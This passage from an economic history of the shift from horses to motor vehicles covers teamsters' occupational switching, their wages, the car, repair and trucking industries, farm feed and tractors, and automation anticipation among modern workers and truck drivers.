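| New occupation | 26–35 in 1920 | 56–65 in 1920 | 26–35 in 1930 | 56–65 in 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General laborer | 12.4 | 21.7 | 15.3 | 24.9 |
| Farmer (owner or tenant) | 15.0 | 22.5 | 9.4 | 19.0 |
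| Truck or tractor driver | 5.3 | 2.1 | 12.8 | 4.9 |
| Manager, official or proprietor | 5.2 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| Any other job | 62.1 | 46.3 | 56.4 | 43.5 |

In the 1920s, 12.8 percent of the youngest leavers became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 4.9 percent of the oldest. About a quarter of the oldest became general laborers, and almost a fifth went into farming, which was losing workers. Across all four age groups, about one leaver in ten became a truck or tractor driver and nearly one in five became a general laborer.

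An earlier paper by Cavounidis and Lang gives two reasons for the difference. A young man has more years left to use a new skill, so he gains more from learning it. An older man has also invested more in his existing skills, so he loses more by moving to a very different job.

The figures for general laborers suggest a further reason, which is that young men were more likely to become truck drivers whatever they had done before. Of the laborers who changed jobs in the 1920s, 5.6 percent of the youngest became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 0.9 percent of the oldest. Having been a teamster helped at every age, probably because teamsters knew the streets and how to load a wagon. It helped older men more in relative terms. Older teamsters were over five times as likely as older laborers to become truck drivers, while young teamsters were a little over twice as likely as young laborers.

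Even so, few of the new driving jobs went to former teamsters. If all 350,657 teamsters in the 1920 recount had left the trade by 1930, and about one in ten had become a truck driver, like the leavers in the linked records, about 36,000 would have become truck drivers. The number of bus, taxi and truck drivers rose by 687,000 that decade. On this rough estimate, about 95 percent of the additional driving jobs went to people who had not been teamsters in 1920.

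The records can't show whether leaving made these men better or worse off. The census did not record wages until 1940. A teamster who became a farmer might have bought a good farm with his savings or gone back to help on a relative's poor one. "Manager, official or proprietor" could mean the owner of a trucking firm or a small shop. The censuses were also ten years apart, so they miss anything that happened in between, such as two years out of work.

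*Occupational Switching During the Second Industrial Revolution* (Hobijn and Kaplan, 2024) found a similar division by age in American factories. It linked census records from 1850 to 1940 to follow manufacturing workers from one census to the next. From 1860 to 1880, 60 percent of craftsmen in their twenties were still craftsmen ten years later. From 1910 to 1940 only 49 percent were, and more of them had moved into office, sales, professional and managerial jobs. Among craftsmen aged 45 to 69, the share who remained craftsmen barely changed, from 66 to 65 percent. The share of machine operators who had become laborers ten years later rose more among older workers, from 2.7 to 14.0 percent, than among those in their twenties, from 2.8 to 11.4 percent.

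These results make the teamsters look less unusual, but they don't support the obsolescence rent in particular. Hobijn and Kaplan explain them with the simpler theory that older workers have more job-specific skill to lose and less time to learn something new. English bootmaking also fits that theory. The trade shrank mainly because young men stopped joining, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026).

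### Pay in five cities

The model's most distinctive prediction is that pay rises before it collapses. To test it, Cavounidis and colleagues used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual union pay scales to track weekly pay for drivers of two-horse wagons in Boston, Chicago, New York, St. Louis and San Francisco from 1913 to 1931. They compared the drivers with workers whose trades had paid about the same in the late 1890s: carpenters, painters, electrical wiremen, building laborers, hod carriers (who carried bricks and mortar) and printing-press feeders.

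They then estimated how teamsters' pay changed relative to pay in the other trades, compared with 1913 to 1916. The method accounts for anything that affected all the trades in a city in a given year, such as local inflation, and for lasting differences between trades in the same city. Teamsters' relative pay began to rise in 1917 and was 8.1 percent higher by 1919. It then fell 19.8 percent between 1919 and 1920, to more than a tenth below its 1913 to 1916 level, and showed no obvious recovery in the 1920s.

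The rise and fall fit the model, but the First World War could also explain the rise, because armies needed goods hauled and employers were short of men. The researchers say it would be foolish to attribute the whole rise to fear of trucks. To check demand for hauling, they looked at railroad freight, most of which needed a wagon at each end. Tonnage was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920 and dipped in 1919, the year teamsters' pay peaked, which is decent evidence against a boom in hauling.

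It is much weaker evidence against a shortage of workers. The army drafted young men in 1917 and 1918, and factories competed for the rest. A shortage of unskilled men would have raised teamsters' pay relative to that of skilled carpenters and wiremen, but less so relative to that of unskilled building laborers. In separate comparisons with each trade, building laborers were the exception to the pattern the researchers expected. That is what one would expect if the war caused the rise, though it doesn't prove that it did. The 8.1 percent estimate is also only marginally significant, so chance could plausibly explain it.

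If teamsters started to worry in about 1910, their pay should have started rising then. But the bureau did not collect teamsters' pay between 1901 and 1912, so the researchers had to use 1913 to 1916 as their normal period, which falls inside the anticipation stage by their own dates. Figures from 1905 would make the wage test far stronger.

Union scales, the pay rates set in union agreements, also cover only part of the trade. In 1920 the Teamsters union's membership was less than 30 percent of the number of teamsters, and some members did other jobs. Non-union drivers may have earned less. The researchers argue that the union still had to follow the market. Its president wrote in 1915 that many members already earned as much as the industry could afford. Pay may have been set differently in Chicago, where some of the independent unions had ties to gangsters, but leaving the city out does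 not change the results much.

The wage evidence is strongest for the collapse in pay after 1919 and weakest for the rise before it. The entry and retention of older men are better evidence for the obsolescence rent than the wages are.

### Testing the idea on modern occupations

The 2023 version of the paper also looked at dressmakers, but in 2024 the researchers replaced them with a test on modern occupations. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations by 2030. Cavounidis and colleagues matched these estimates to American survey data for the 301 largest occupations from 2005 to 2019 to see whether the riskier ones followed the same pattern as teamsters.

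An occupation with a high score may already have lost work to computers, in which case falling employment would be displacement, not anticipation. So they repeated the test on the 171 occupations that had grown between 2005 and 2013, and again on the 152 of these whose employment did not then fall by more than 18 percent. The table shows the difference in annual growth between an occupation that was certain to be computerized and one that had no risk.

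| Occupations | Employment | Weekly earnings | Average age of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 301 | −3.5% | +0.37% | +0.06 years |
| The 171 that had grown | −2.3% | +0.21% | +0.04 years |
| The 152 with no large later fall | −2.0% | +0.23% | +0.05 years |

If employers had simply wanted fewer of these workers, both employment and pay should have grown more slowly. Pay grew slightly faster instead, which suggests that workers were avoiding these jobs. The effect on pay is small, though, at about 3 percent over 14 years in the last row, while employment ends up about 25 percent lower.

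Some of the pay rise came from changes in who did these jobs. Older and better-educated workers tend to earn more. When the researchers adjusted for such differences, the pay effect for the whole period fell by more than half and was no longer clearly different from zero. The effect held up better for 2013 to 2019, after Frey and Osborne had published their scores. Pay also grew about 0.25 percent a year faster for people who stayed in the same risky occupation for a year.

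This too has a rival explanation. Occupations with high scores tended to pay badly, and in the later 2010s low pay in the United States rose quickly as unemployment fell and many states raised their minimum wages. Cashiers might have had faster raises than engineers even if they had no fear of computers. The slower growth of employment and the ageing are harder to explain this way. But the test does not measure what workers believed, so the link to fear of computers is still a guess.

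### Truck drivers waiting for self-driving trucks

The paper's findings on today's truck drivers are tentative. Their employment in recent years fell, stayed level or grew, depending on the survey and the definition of a truck driver. In the 2023 version, Cavounidis and colleagues showed that truckers' relative employment dropped in early 2020 while their relative earnings rose, but the pandemic could explain both.

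The evidence on age is clearer. For the 2024 version, the researchers compared men who became or remained truck drivers in 2015 to 2018 with those who did so in 2005 and 2006, and then compared the change with that in occupations at little risk from computers, such as construction management and cooking. Men aged 30 to 45 had become much less likely to enter trucking, while older men, except those near retirement, had become more likely to enter. Truckers aged 46 to 56 had become more likely to stay. But men under 30, who had the most to lose, entered at about the same relative rate as before. The researchers acknowledge that this is the opposite of what the theory predicts, and they think it is too early to conclude that truckers are in the anticipation stage.

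Truckers' opinions don't settle the question either. In a survey the paper cites, most seemed to think self-driving trucks were too far off to affect anyone but the youngest drivers. But people who expect the job to disappear soon are unlikely to become truck drivers, so a survey of truck drivers will miss many of them.

A newer study, *End of the Road?* (Salman 2025), comes closer to showing cause and effect by comparing places. It counts commercial truck licenses in California zip codes before and after Waymo began offering robotaxi rides there. The share of license holders who could drive heavy trucks fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point compared with other zip codes in the same county, a large drop given the statewide average of 2.8 percent. Robotaxis do not haul freight, so they took no work from these drivers, but they may have convinced people that self-driving trucks were coming.

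However, Waymo chose where to operate, and the neighborhoods it chose may have been losing truck drivers for other reasons, such as rising rents. So Salman studied New York State, where Waymo was not running a service, and used Facebook data to measure how many friends people in each zip code had in places with robotaxis. Where people had more such friends, a smaller share took out or renewed heavy-truck licenses. One standard deviation more exposure lowered that share by 0.23 percentage points, or 9 percent of its average. Among young people it fell by 0.41 points. Salman found no similar effect for bus and local delivery drivers, whose jobs are harder to automate, or from having friends in cities without robotaxis.

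This evidence compares people who had heard more about the technology with people who had heard less, so it shows more convincingly than the teamster records that workers can react to a technology before it arrives. It is still indirect, since zip codes whose residents have many friends in San Francisco may be changing in other ways too. Salman also found that truckers in more exposed areas worked longer hours and earned more, as they would if employers had to pay extra to keep them.

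By 2026 a small number of autonomous trucks were on the road. Those of Aurora, one of the leading developers, had driven 440,000 miles by June (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*). Its manufacturing partner, Roush, hoped to be building 1,000 trucks a year by December (FleetOwner, 2026, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*). In August California issued its first permits to test such trucks, days after the Teamsters union, which now represents truck drivers, had sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers, and so few driverless trucks are in service that they can't have displaced many of those drivers yet. Any shift so far in who takes up trucking must therefore come from what people expect of automation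 or from causes unrelated to it.

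## Industry histories: from carriage shops to garages, filling stations and trucking

Linked census records show which jobs people moved into, but not why there were garages and trucking firms to hire them, or whether businesses that had depended on horses created those jobs. Histories of firms and trades can help answer those questions. Some carriage makers and blacksmiths went into the car business, but far too few to have built or staffed the industries that grew up around it.

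### Carriage makers

In 1890 more than 10,000 American shops and factories made wagons and carriages, as Harrold (2020) reports in *The Amesbury Vehicle*, a history of the trade in a small Massachusetts town. Most were small, but Kinney writes in *The Carriage Trade* that Studebaker was making a hundred wagons a day in 1880. By 1910 car making had risen from 150th to 21st among American industries by value of output, and by every available measure it mattered more to the economy than wagons and carriages, according to Flink in *The Car Culture*. The Carriage Builders' National Association met for the last time in 1926.

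Amesbury's carriage trade was already in trouble when the car arrived. Jacob Huntington started making carriages there in 1853. He chose one popular style, used patterns and gauges to make parts alike, and gave each worker a fixed job at a fixed station. The method needed little money and hardly any powered machinery, so his neighbors could easily copy it. One shop made 475 carriages a year with 25 workers. But large factories elsewhere could undercut shops like these, and the town's trade never recovered from the depression of the 1890s.

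After 1900 the Amesbury shops switched quickly to car bodies. An early car body was much like a carriage body, with a wooden frame, many coats of paint and upholstered seats, so the shops could keep using the same skills. Harrold dates the town's vehicle trade from 1853 to 1928, so car bodies extended it by about 25 years.

Studebaker became a leading car maker, but it bought much of its expertise. It first sold cars made by E-M-F, a Detroit company, and later took the company over (Klepper 2001, *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*). Two of E-M-F's founders had worked for Ford and Cadillac. William Durant, who built General Motors around Buick, had also run a carriage firm. In both cases the carriage business provided money and managers, but the knowledge of how to build a car came from elsewhere.

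Studebaker is a famous example because it lasted. The main danger of relying on company histories is survivorship bias. Firms that survive leave archives, museums and loyal customers, while thousands of wagon shops closed without leaving any record. A reader who knows only the survivors will think that adapting was normal.

Klepper's data avoid part of the problem because they start from a list of every make of car sold in the United States from 1895 to 1966, including hundreds that soon failed. He traced the origins of the 725 firms that made them. In the table, "existing firms" had another business before they made cars. "Heads of other firms" covers new car companies started by someone who had run a firm in another business. "Former car workers" covers firms with at least one founder who had worked for or founded an earlier car maker.

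| Years of entry | All new car makers | Existing firms | Heads of other firms | Former car workers | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1895–1904 | 219 | 46 | 45 | 16 | 112 |
| 1905–1909 | 271 | 43 | 32 | 47 | 149 |
| 1910–1966 | 235 | 31 | 31 | 82 | 91 |

Carriage makers rarely became car makers. Klepper's list includes only 120 existing firms that moved into car making, and some of those had made engines or bicycles. Even if all 120 had been carriage makers, they would have equaled about 2 percent of the 5,492 carriage and wagon establishments of 1909. The share that adapted in some way was higher, because the list leaves out shops that turned to repairs or, like Amesbury's, made bodies for other firms' cars.

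Those that tried did better than most. In any given year, an existing firm from the carriage, bicycle or engine business was about 56 percent less likely to stop making cars than a firm with no relevant background that entered at the same time. For existing firms from other businesses, the figure was about 32 percent. These figures may be somewhat too high, because Klepper took the founders' backgrounds mainly from short company histories in a catalog of American cars and counted a firm as having no relevant background when the histories mentioned none. A firm that folded after a year probably left a thinner record, which was more likely to omit its founder's years in a carriage shop.

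### Blacksmiths and mechanics

Blacksmiths had been losing work to factories for half a century before the car. In *Gallman Revisited*, Atack and Margo (2017) studied blacksmith shops in the manufacturing censuses of 1850, 1860 and 1870. The 1860 census counted 7,504 shops with 15,720 workers, about two per shop. Only lumber mills, flour mills and shoemakers had more establishments, according to extracts from the published article quoted on the blog Conversable Economist (2019).

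These smiths made plows, hoes, axes, pots and wheels as well as horseshoes. Factories that specialized in one of these products made more per worker than a smith who made all of them, so the smiths gradually stopped competing. Some of the best became manufacturers themselves, including John Deere, who went on to make plows in large numbers. Other men who might once have opened a smithy took factory jobs instead. By the end of the century, blacksmiths made so few goods that the manufacturing census no longer gave them their own category.

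Factories had left blacksmiths with mostly repairs and horseshoeing, which made them depend more on horses just before cars replaced horses. That work was enough to support 238,000 blacksmiths and forgemen in 1910, when the country had about as many horses as it ever would.

Blacksmiths could turn to repairing early cars, which needed someone who could straighten an axle or make a part that no shop stocked. According to FenderBender's *YesterWreck*, a column on the history of car repair, a well-equipped early garage might have its own blacksmith shop, machine shop and area for vulcanizing tires. Flink says that smiths readily accepted the car because it brought them business, while horse breeders and livery stable owners fought it.

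It is much harder to say how many smiths became mechanics. Most of the evidence consists of local stories, such as that of Bert Wikle, whose workshop appears in Unseen Histories' *A Blacksmith in Illinois*. In Reading, Pennsylvania, the city directory listed only seven blacksmiths by the early 1930s, and three of them still shod horses, according to American Farriers Journal. The trade had nearly vanished from the town, but the count doesn't show whether the other smiths had opened garages, retired or moved away. Survivorship bias also affects the local stories, because a family that has run a garage for three generations is likely to know that it began as a smithy, while the descendants of a smith who became a laborer have less reason to tell his story.

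Census counts limit how many car mechanics could have been former blacksmiths. There were 448,000 car mechanics in 1940. If every blacksmith and forgeman of 1910 had become a mechanic and was still working thirty years later, they would have filled just over half of those jobs. Many had died or retired by then, so most mechanics must have come from elsewhere. A large share of smiths could still have made the move. If 50,000 had, they would have been a fifth of the blacksmiths and forgemen of 1910 but only about a tenth of the mechanics of 1940.

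Linked census records could settle the question, as they did for teamsters. A researcher would have to search the later census answers of former blacksmiths for words such as "auto" and "garage".

Even smiths who became auto mechanics had to keep learning, because skill at the forge helped them fix a bent axle but not a faulty electrical system. Kersten, in a review of Kevin Borg's history *Auto Mechanics*, describes mechanics who struggled to keep up with a constantly changing workplace.

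### Car makers and Detroit

Car making was the first of the new industries. In 1907 alone, 82 firms entered it, and the number of firms peaked at 272 in 1909 before falling to nine by 1941. Yet the number of car-factory operatives rose about tenfold from 1910 to 1940, so company failures are a poor guide to the number of jobs in an industry.

Klepper attributes the shake-out to the advantages of size. Suppose a new machine costs $50,000 and saves $5 on every car. A firm that makes 100,000 cars a year recovers the cost in about five weeks, but a firm that makes 2,000 needs five years. The larger firm therefore invests more, cuts its costs further and grows faster. Firms that started early had more time to grow, and eventually prices fell so low that new firms could no longer enter profitably.

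Klepper found that early and late entrants were about equally likely to fail in their first few years, but by age 15, firms that had entered before 1905 were 76 percent less likely to fail in a given year than those that had entered after 1909. If a single invention such as the assembly line had caused the shake-out, early firms should instead have had an advantage at first that faded with time.

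As the industry shrank to a few firms, it also concentrated around Detroit. None of the 69 firms that entered between 1895 and 1900 started in Detroit, and the Detroit area attracted only 15 percent of all entrants, but by 1915 it produced 13 of the 15 leading makes. Four firms there, Olds, Cadillac, Ford and Buick, did very well early on. Employees who left these firms started 22 car companies, which in turn produced 19 more, and most stayed nearby. *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital* (Klepper, 2007), a later version of the argument, traces many of these departures to disputes inside the parent firm.

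Other economists give more credit to Detroit itself. In *The Determinants of Geographic Concentration of Industry*, Cabral, Wang and Xu (2011) fitted a model to the industry's history and concluded that the local economy mattered more than spinoffs, mainly because related local industries produced new car makers. *Scaling Production* questions Klepper's use of firm survival to measure success. By that measure, a company that made a few hundred cars a year for two decades would look more successful than one that made thousands and was soon sold.

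Klepper's best evidence against a local advantage is that inexperienced firms did no better in Detroit than elsewhere. None of those in Detroit lasted more than ten years, while some elsewhere did. If skilled labor and nearby suppliers had been decisive, they should have helped every firm. But Klepper also found that until 1916 Detroit firms were about three times as likely to produce a spinoff as equally successful firms elsewhere. The quality of the parent firms can't explain this, so something about Detroit probably did matter.

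For the workers who lost their jobs, where the car industry settled mattered more than why it settled there. Harrold names the five leading carriage cities as Cincinnati, Chicago, St. Louis, Amesbury and New Haven, and the car industry settled in none of them. Detroit grew about six-fold between 1900 and 1930, but a wheelwright in Cincinnati who wanted one of its factory jobs had to move more than 200 miles.

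### Ford's five-dollar day

Early car factories relied on craftsmen. Ford had 450 employees in 1908 and bought its parts from outside machine shops. The parts did not fit together well, so skilled men filed and adjusted them by hand. In 1910 about two-thirds of the workforce were still foremen or skilled mechanics. Over the next few years Ford introduced parts that needed no fitting, machines that did a single job, and the moving assembly line.

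These changes created tasks that hardly anyone had done before, such as putting the same nut on the same bolt all day. People did them because no machine of the time could pick up a loose part, line it up and fasten it on a moving chassis. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) cites a student who worked at Ford for a summer and said most of the jobs took five to ten minutes to learn. By 1914 three-quarters of the workforce were foreign-born, and more than half had recently arrived from unindustrialized parts of southern and eastern Europe. The new work was open to people with no trade and little English, which helps explain how the industry could hire so fast without drawing on carriage makers.

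In 1913 Ford had an average of 13,623 workers, and 50,448 people left. Ford replaced its workforce almost four times that year, while a Detroit plant might replace its own twice in a normal year. About one Ford worker in ten was absent on a typical day.

In January 1914 Ford cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raised the minimum pay from about $2.34 a day to $5. Half of the five dollars was wages and the other half was "profits", which depended on a worker's conduct at work and at home (Meyer 1981, *The Five Dollar Day*). Ford sent 150 inspectors to workers' homes to check their savings, cleanliness and drinking. Women and most men under 22 were not eligible at first, and Ford soon required six months' service as well.

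About 12,000 men came to the gates in freezing weather, and the police used a fire hose to disperse them. The number of people who left fell to 6,508 in 1914. Raff and Summers estimate that output per worker rose 40 to 70 percent more than the earlier trend would predict. Profits also rose.

Economists have argued ever since about why it worked. An efficiency wage is pay that an employer sets above the going rate because it raises profits, for example because workers quit less or try harder. Lower turnover can't have paid for much of the increase. Raff and Summers put the cost of training a replacement at $30 and found that the daily turnover rate fell by about half a percentage point, after allowing for that year's recession. That saved Ford about 16 cents per worker per day, or 6 percent of the $2.66 raise. Extra effort seems a better explanation. One foreman recalled that managers wanted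 twice as much work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines".

Raff later rejected the efficiency-wage explanation, arguing in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (1988) that Ford was sharing its large profits with its workers to prevent collective action. This fits the new factory well, because a few men could halt a whole assembly line by stopping work. The two explanations are hard to separate with evidence from one company, particularly when Ford was also installing new machinery and the Detroit job market was getting worse.

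Either way, Ford could afford the raise only because each car took so much less labor. The labor cost of a Model T chassis rose 43 percent, from $17.03 in December 1913 to $24.39 a year later, while Ford's minimum wage more than doubled.

### Why productivity first added jobs and later cut them

For decades, car makers employed more and more people even as each car took less labor to build. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains this by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent.

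The number of workers an industry needs equals the number of products it sells divided by the number each worker makes. Suppose wages are the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on every saving. A one percent rise in output per worker then cuts the price by one percent, and for small changes

% change in jobs = (elasticity − 1) × % change in output per worker

If the elasticity is 2, a 1 percent gain in productivity raises sales by 2 percent and jobs by 1 percent. If it is 0.5, the same gain raises sales by 0.5 percent, and jobs fall by 0.5 percent.

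The same industry can go from one situation to the other. In a hypothetical town of 1,500 households, the most each household would pay for a car is spread evenly from nothing to $1,500, and a car worker earns $500 a year. The table shows what happens as productivity rises and the price falls.

| Cars per worker per year | Price | Cars sold per year | Price elasticity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
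| 0.4 | $1,250 | 250 | 5 | 625 |
| 0.5 | $1,000 | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 0.67 | $750 | 750 | 1 | 1,125 |
| 1 | $500 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 2 | $250 | 1,250 | 0.2 | 625 |

At $1,000, a 1 percent price cut ($10) brings in ten new buyers, an increase of 2 percent. At $500, a 1 percent cut ($5) brings in five, an increase of half a percent, because most households that want a car already have one. Employment rises until the price drops to $750, then declines, even though productivity keeps growing. Bessen shows that employment also rises and then falls under many other distributions of what buyers will pay.

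Bessen's estimates for cars fit this pattern. The elasticity fell from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. By the formula, a one percent productivity gain would have raised employment by almost 6 percent in 1910 and cut it by 0.85 percent in 2007. The predicted number of production workers in the car industry follows the actual number closely over the century, apart from a slump in the Depression and a surge during the Second World War. The elasticity also fell for cotton cloth, from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, and for steel, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982.

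The pattern is more reliable than the exact figures, because Bessen fitted one demand curve to a long period in which roads, credit and the cars themselves all improved. If some people bought a car because the road to town now had a hard surface, the method may attribute their purchase to the lower price and overestimate the elasticity. But the argument depends only on the elasticity being above one early on and below one later. State records compiled by Eli, Hausman and Rhode provide separate support for this. They show that car ownership became much less sensitive to income between 1909 and 1919, and in Bessen's model, sensitivity to income and to price fall together.

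A more serious limit is that the argument works only when people still do part of the job. Trucks made hauling cheaper and people bought more of it, but the extra demand created no work for horses, because trucks did not need them. Bessen made the same distinction for AI in 2019. He expected that over the next ten or twenty years AI would usually take over some of a worker's tasks rather than the whole job, but said that demand would stop mattering to workers in any job it took over completely.

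### Parts, dealers and credit

The parts trade grew alongside the car makers, and many of its firms came from older metalworking businesses. Olds, the first company to build cars in large numbers, bought its engines, transmissions and radiators from outside. Some suppliers became car makers. Henry Leland, who had supplied Olds with engines, put an improved version into the first Cadillac, and the Dodge brothers supplied Olds and then Ford before making their own cars. Argyres and Mostafa, in a study of companies founded by former car workers, point out that the engine was the most expensive part of a car and that whether to make or buy it was a major decision for any new firm.

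Parts makers hired machinists to set up tools, less skilled people to run them, and inspectors to check that the pieces were the right size. A cheap car with few extras left other firms plenty to sell. Many owners created more business by modifying their cars after buying them, a habit that Wells (2007) discusses in *The Road to the Model T*.

A company's history can also exaggerate the number of jobs it created. Between 1908 and 1913 Ford's workforce grew from 450 to 14,000, but its output fell from roughly 24 cars per worker to 18, even though assembly had become much faster. This was mainly because Ford had started making parts it used to buy. Some of the 13,550 jobs it added therefore replaced work in its suppliers' shops.

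Cars were easy to sell at first. According to Flink, demand far exceeded supply, and buyers paid cash on delivery and got no warranty. The first dealers often came from other trades. In 1900 the bicycle manufacturer Albert Pope said that 15,000 of his agents were clamoring for cars to sell. A dealer demonstrated the car, taught the buyer to drive it and kept spare parts.

The dealer's job grew once easy sales became scarce. By the 1920s many customers already owned a car, so the dealer had to price the old one and resell it. Someone also had to judge whether a buyer could keep up monthly payments. General Motors set up its own finance company in 1919, and car lending became a large business over the next decade. It needed clerks, salesmen and debt collectors, few of whom handled cars.

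### Repair and fuel

Factory jobs depended on how many cars people bought each year, while repair and fuel jobs depended on how many were on the road. The next table compares the census counts of mechanics and attendants with the number of all registered cars and trucks. The attendant counts include parking lot attendants, and there is no separate count of car mechanics before 1940.

| Year | Vehicles per mechanic | Vehicles per filling-station or parking attendant |
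|---|---|---|
| 1920 | – | about 510 |
| 1930 | – | 185 |
| 1940 | 72 | 132 |
| 1950 | 71 | 193 |

The number of vehicles per mechanic hardly changed between 1940 and 1950, although the country added more than 16 million vehicles. With only two dates, this could be a coincidence, since cars may have become more reliable while people drove them further. But it fits what is known about repair work, which was hard to standardize. Ford could design a job that a newcomer could learn in ten minutes because every chassis on the line was the same. A mechanic had to work out what was wrong with each car, which might be ten years old and already repaired by someone else. Factory methods also did not suit small shops spread over every town.

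In the early years of the car, a paid driver often did the repairs, and many mechanics learned on the job. By 1909 some livery stables were becoming garages. They suited the new business because they stood in the middle of town, had large doors and open floors, and already had customers who paid to store or hire a vehicle.

Selling fuel needed no such skill. Drivers first bought gasoline from general stores and other shops that had sold kerosene for lamps, and the people who served them counted as shopkeepers or clerks. This is probably the main reason the first figure in the attendants' column is so high. Specialized filling stations spread in the 1920s. Their attendants pumped gasoline, checked the oil and put air in the tires.

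Many filling stations were tiny. In 1950 there were about three owners or managers for every four attendants, so an attendant's boss probably worked the pumps too. Pumping gasoline was a job for a young man without much training, and running a station was a way for someone with modest savings to go into business. Drivers could have pumped their own gasoline, but many places banned self-service as a fire risk. When the bans ended, customers took over most of the work, so attendants were displaced without robots.

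### Roads, trucking and the roadside

Unlike the other new industries, road building depended mainly on taxes. New York began requiring car registration in 1901, and 36 states required it by 1910. Most of them spent the fees on better roads, so motorists who had resented registration came to favor higher fees, according to Flink. From 1916 the federal government matched what the states spent on certain roads. Oregon introduced the first state gasoline tax in 1919, and every state had one within about ten years.

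Road crews surveyed the route, cut through hills, laid the surface and then kept repairing it. Horses did much of the early hauling, so for a few years the car created work for them. Farmers earned money working with their own teams, or worked a few days a year instead of paying road tax. Southern states also used unpaid convicts in chain gangs. In the 1930s federal relief programs hired unemployed men to build roads, partly because the work needed so many people. Because governments decided both how many miles to build and how many people to hire, demand for travel explains road jobs less well than it explains garage jobs.

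Trucking became a large employer in the 1920s. A truck driver steered through traffic, loaded and unloaded, dealt with customers, and fixed breakdowns far from any garage. Each driver handled one vehicle, as a teamster had, but could carry much more freight in a day. The number of drivers still grew because, as with cars, demand rose by more than enough to make up for the labor saved. Cheap hauling brought in business that wagons had never had, such as taking milk and livestock from a farm to a distant city without stopping at a railroad station.

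Former teamsters filled only a small part of these jobs, as the linked records showed. Many people with other occupations also drove trucks. In 1950 there were nearly five registered trucks for every bus, taxi and truck driver in the census, because farmers, grocers and builders drove their own. A farmer with a truck could haul for his neighbors in the slack season and gradually turn the hauling into a business. When Congress began regulating interstate trucking in 1935, it largely exempted trucks that carried unprocessed farm goods, so farmers could still enter trucking this way.

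Roadside businesses came last, because they needed a steady stream of people far from home. Flink reports an estimate that several thousand Americans took cross-country vacations by car as early as 1904, but tourist cabins and drive-in restaurants spread mainly in the 1920s. The word "motel" dates from the middle of that decade. Families who lived along a highway could rent out a few cabins and sell meals. Women, whom the car factories seldom hired, did much of the cooking and cleaning. The census doesn't separate highway waitresses from other waitresses, just as it doesn't separate Ford's typists from other typists.

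Some of the new businesses did not last. Early cars had no roof or only a folding one, and their owners paid to keep them indoors, so parking garages spread through cities. Closed cars became popular in the 1920s, and by the late 1930s far fewer owners needed indoor parking. According to FenderBender, the garages that survived in residential areas became the first neighborhood repair and body shops.

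## Farms, feed and tractors

None of the counts of lost jobs includes the people who grew food for horses. The census recorded a farmer who sold oats to city stables as a farmer, and he was still a farmer after the stables closed. But feed was probably the largest business that depended on horses. When the horses disappeared, farmers lost that market and began to produce other things on the land that had fed them.

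### The land that fed horses

A mature farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a study of the tractor on American farms from 1910 to 1960. Between 1880 and 1920, feeding horses and mules took roughly 27 percent of the country's harvested cropland. That area peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915, then fell to 65 million in 1930 and 5 million in 1960. Around 1910, farm horses and mules also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture, most of which farmers later used for cattle.

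Of the 93 million acres used to grow horse feed in 1915, 14 million fed horses in cities and mines. By 1930, that had fallen to 2 million. The owners of these horses bought feed with cash, so farmers lost customers when the owners switched to trucks. Farm horses mostly ate what farmers grew, so a farmer who got rid of his team lost no sales, but he could use the spare land to grow crops for the market. Both the lost sales and the extra crops put downward pressure on crop prices.

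Other estimates for the 1920s are of a similar size. *Sources of Power on Minnesota Farms* (Cavert, 1930) compared several, which ranged from 15 million to 21 million acres released since the war. These estimates assumed that each remaining horse ate as much as before, but on a group of New York farms the grain fed per horse had fallen by 21 percent. After allowing for this, Cavert estimated that 28 million acres had been released by 1929, nearly 8 percent of the land in crops at the end of the war. Olmstead and Rhode's figures also imply 28 million acres, but for 1915 to 1930.

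The price of hay, adjusted for inflation, fell by about half between 1910 and 1930. Some of that fall was unrelated to horses, because farm prices were falling generally. *Not guilty?* (Federico 2005), a study of farming before the Great Depression, used a similar adjustment and found that American farm prices fell about 2 percent a year from 1910 to 1929, or nearly a third in all. Hay prices fell further than the average, as one would expect of a crop that was losing many of its buyers.

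### Why horses and tractors overlapped for so long

The first gasoline tractors were huge machines modelled on steam plows. They could plow, harrow and run a thresher by a belt, but they were too big to pull a cultivator between rows of growing corn or cotton without crushing the plants. So a corn farmer who bought a tractor for spring plowing still needed horses for weeding in early summer, and had to feed them all year.

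Cavert surveyed 538 Minnesota farms in 1929, most of them more prosperous than average. Only 11 of 233 farmers with tractors used them to cultivate corn, and a tractor had replaced just two horses on average.

Designers removed the obstacles one at a time. The Fordson of 1917 was the first mass-produced tractor, and the McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose model that could cultivate row crops. The Farmall could also power the machine it towed, through a power take-off. Rubber tires, which one maker introduced on new models in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Good air filters also mattered. Roy Bainer, an early tractor owner who became a leading agricultural engineer, recalled that without one his machines needed engine repairs within a year. General-purpose models rose from 38 percent of tractor sales in 1935 to 85 percent in 1940, and by the early 1940s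 most farms no longer needed horses.

Many kept them anyway. Olmstead and Rhode give the percentage of farms with each kind of power:

| Power on the farm | 1940 | 1945 | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules, no tractor | 53.0 | 38.8 | 30.5 | 17.4 |
| Both | 18.6 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| Tractor, no horses or mules | 4.5 | 9.5 | 23.2 | 37.6 |
| Neither | 23.9 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 24.7 |

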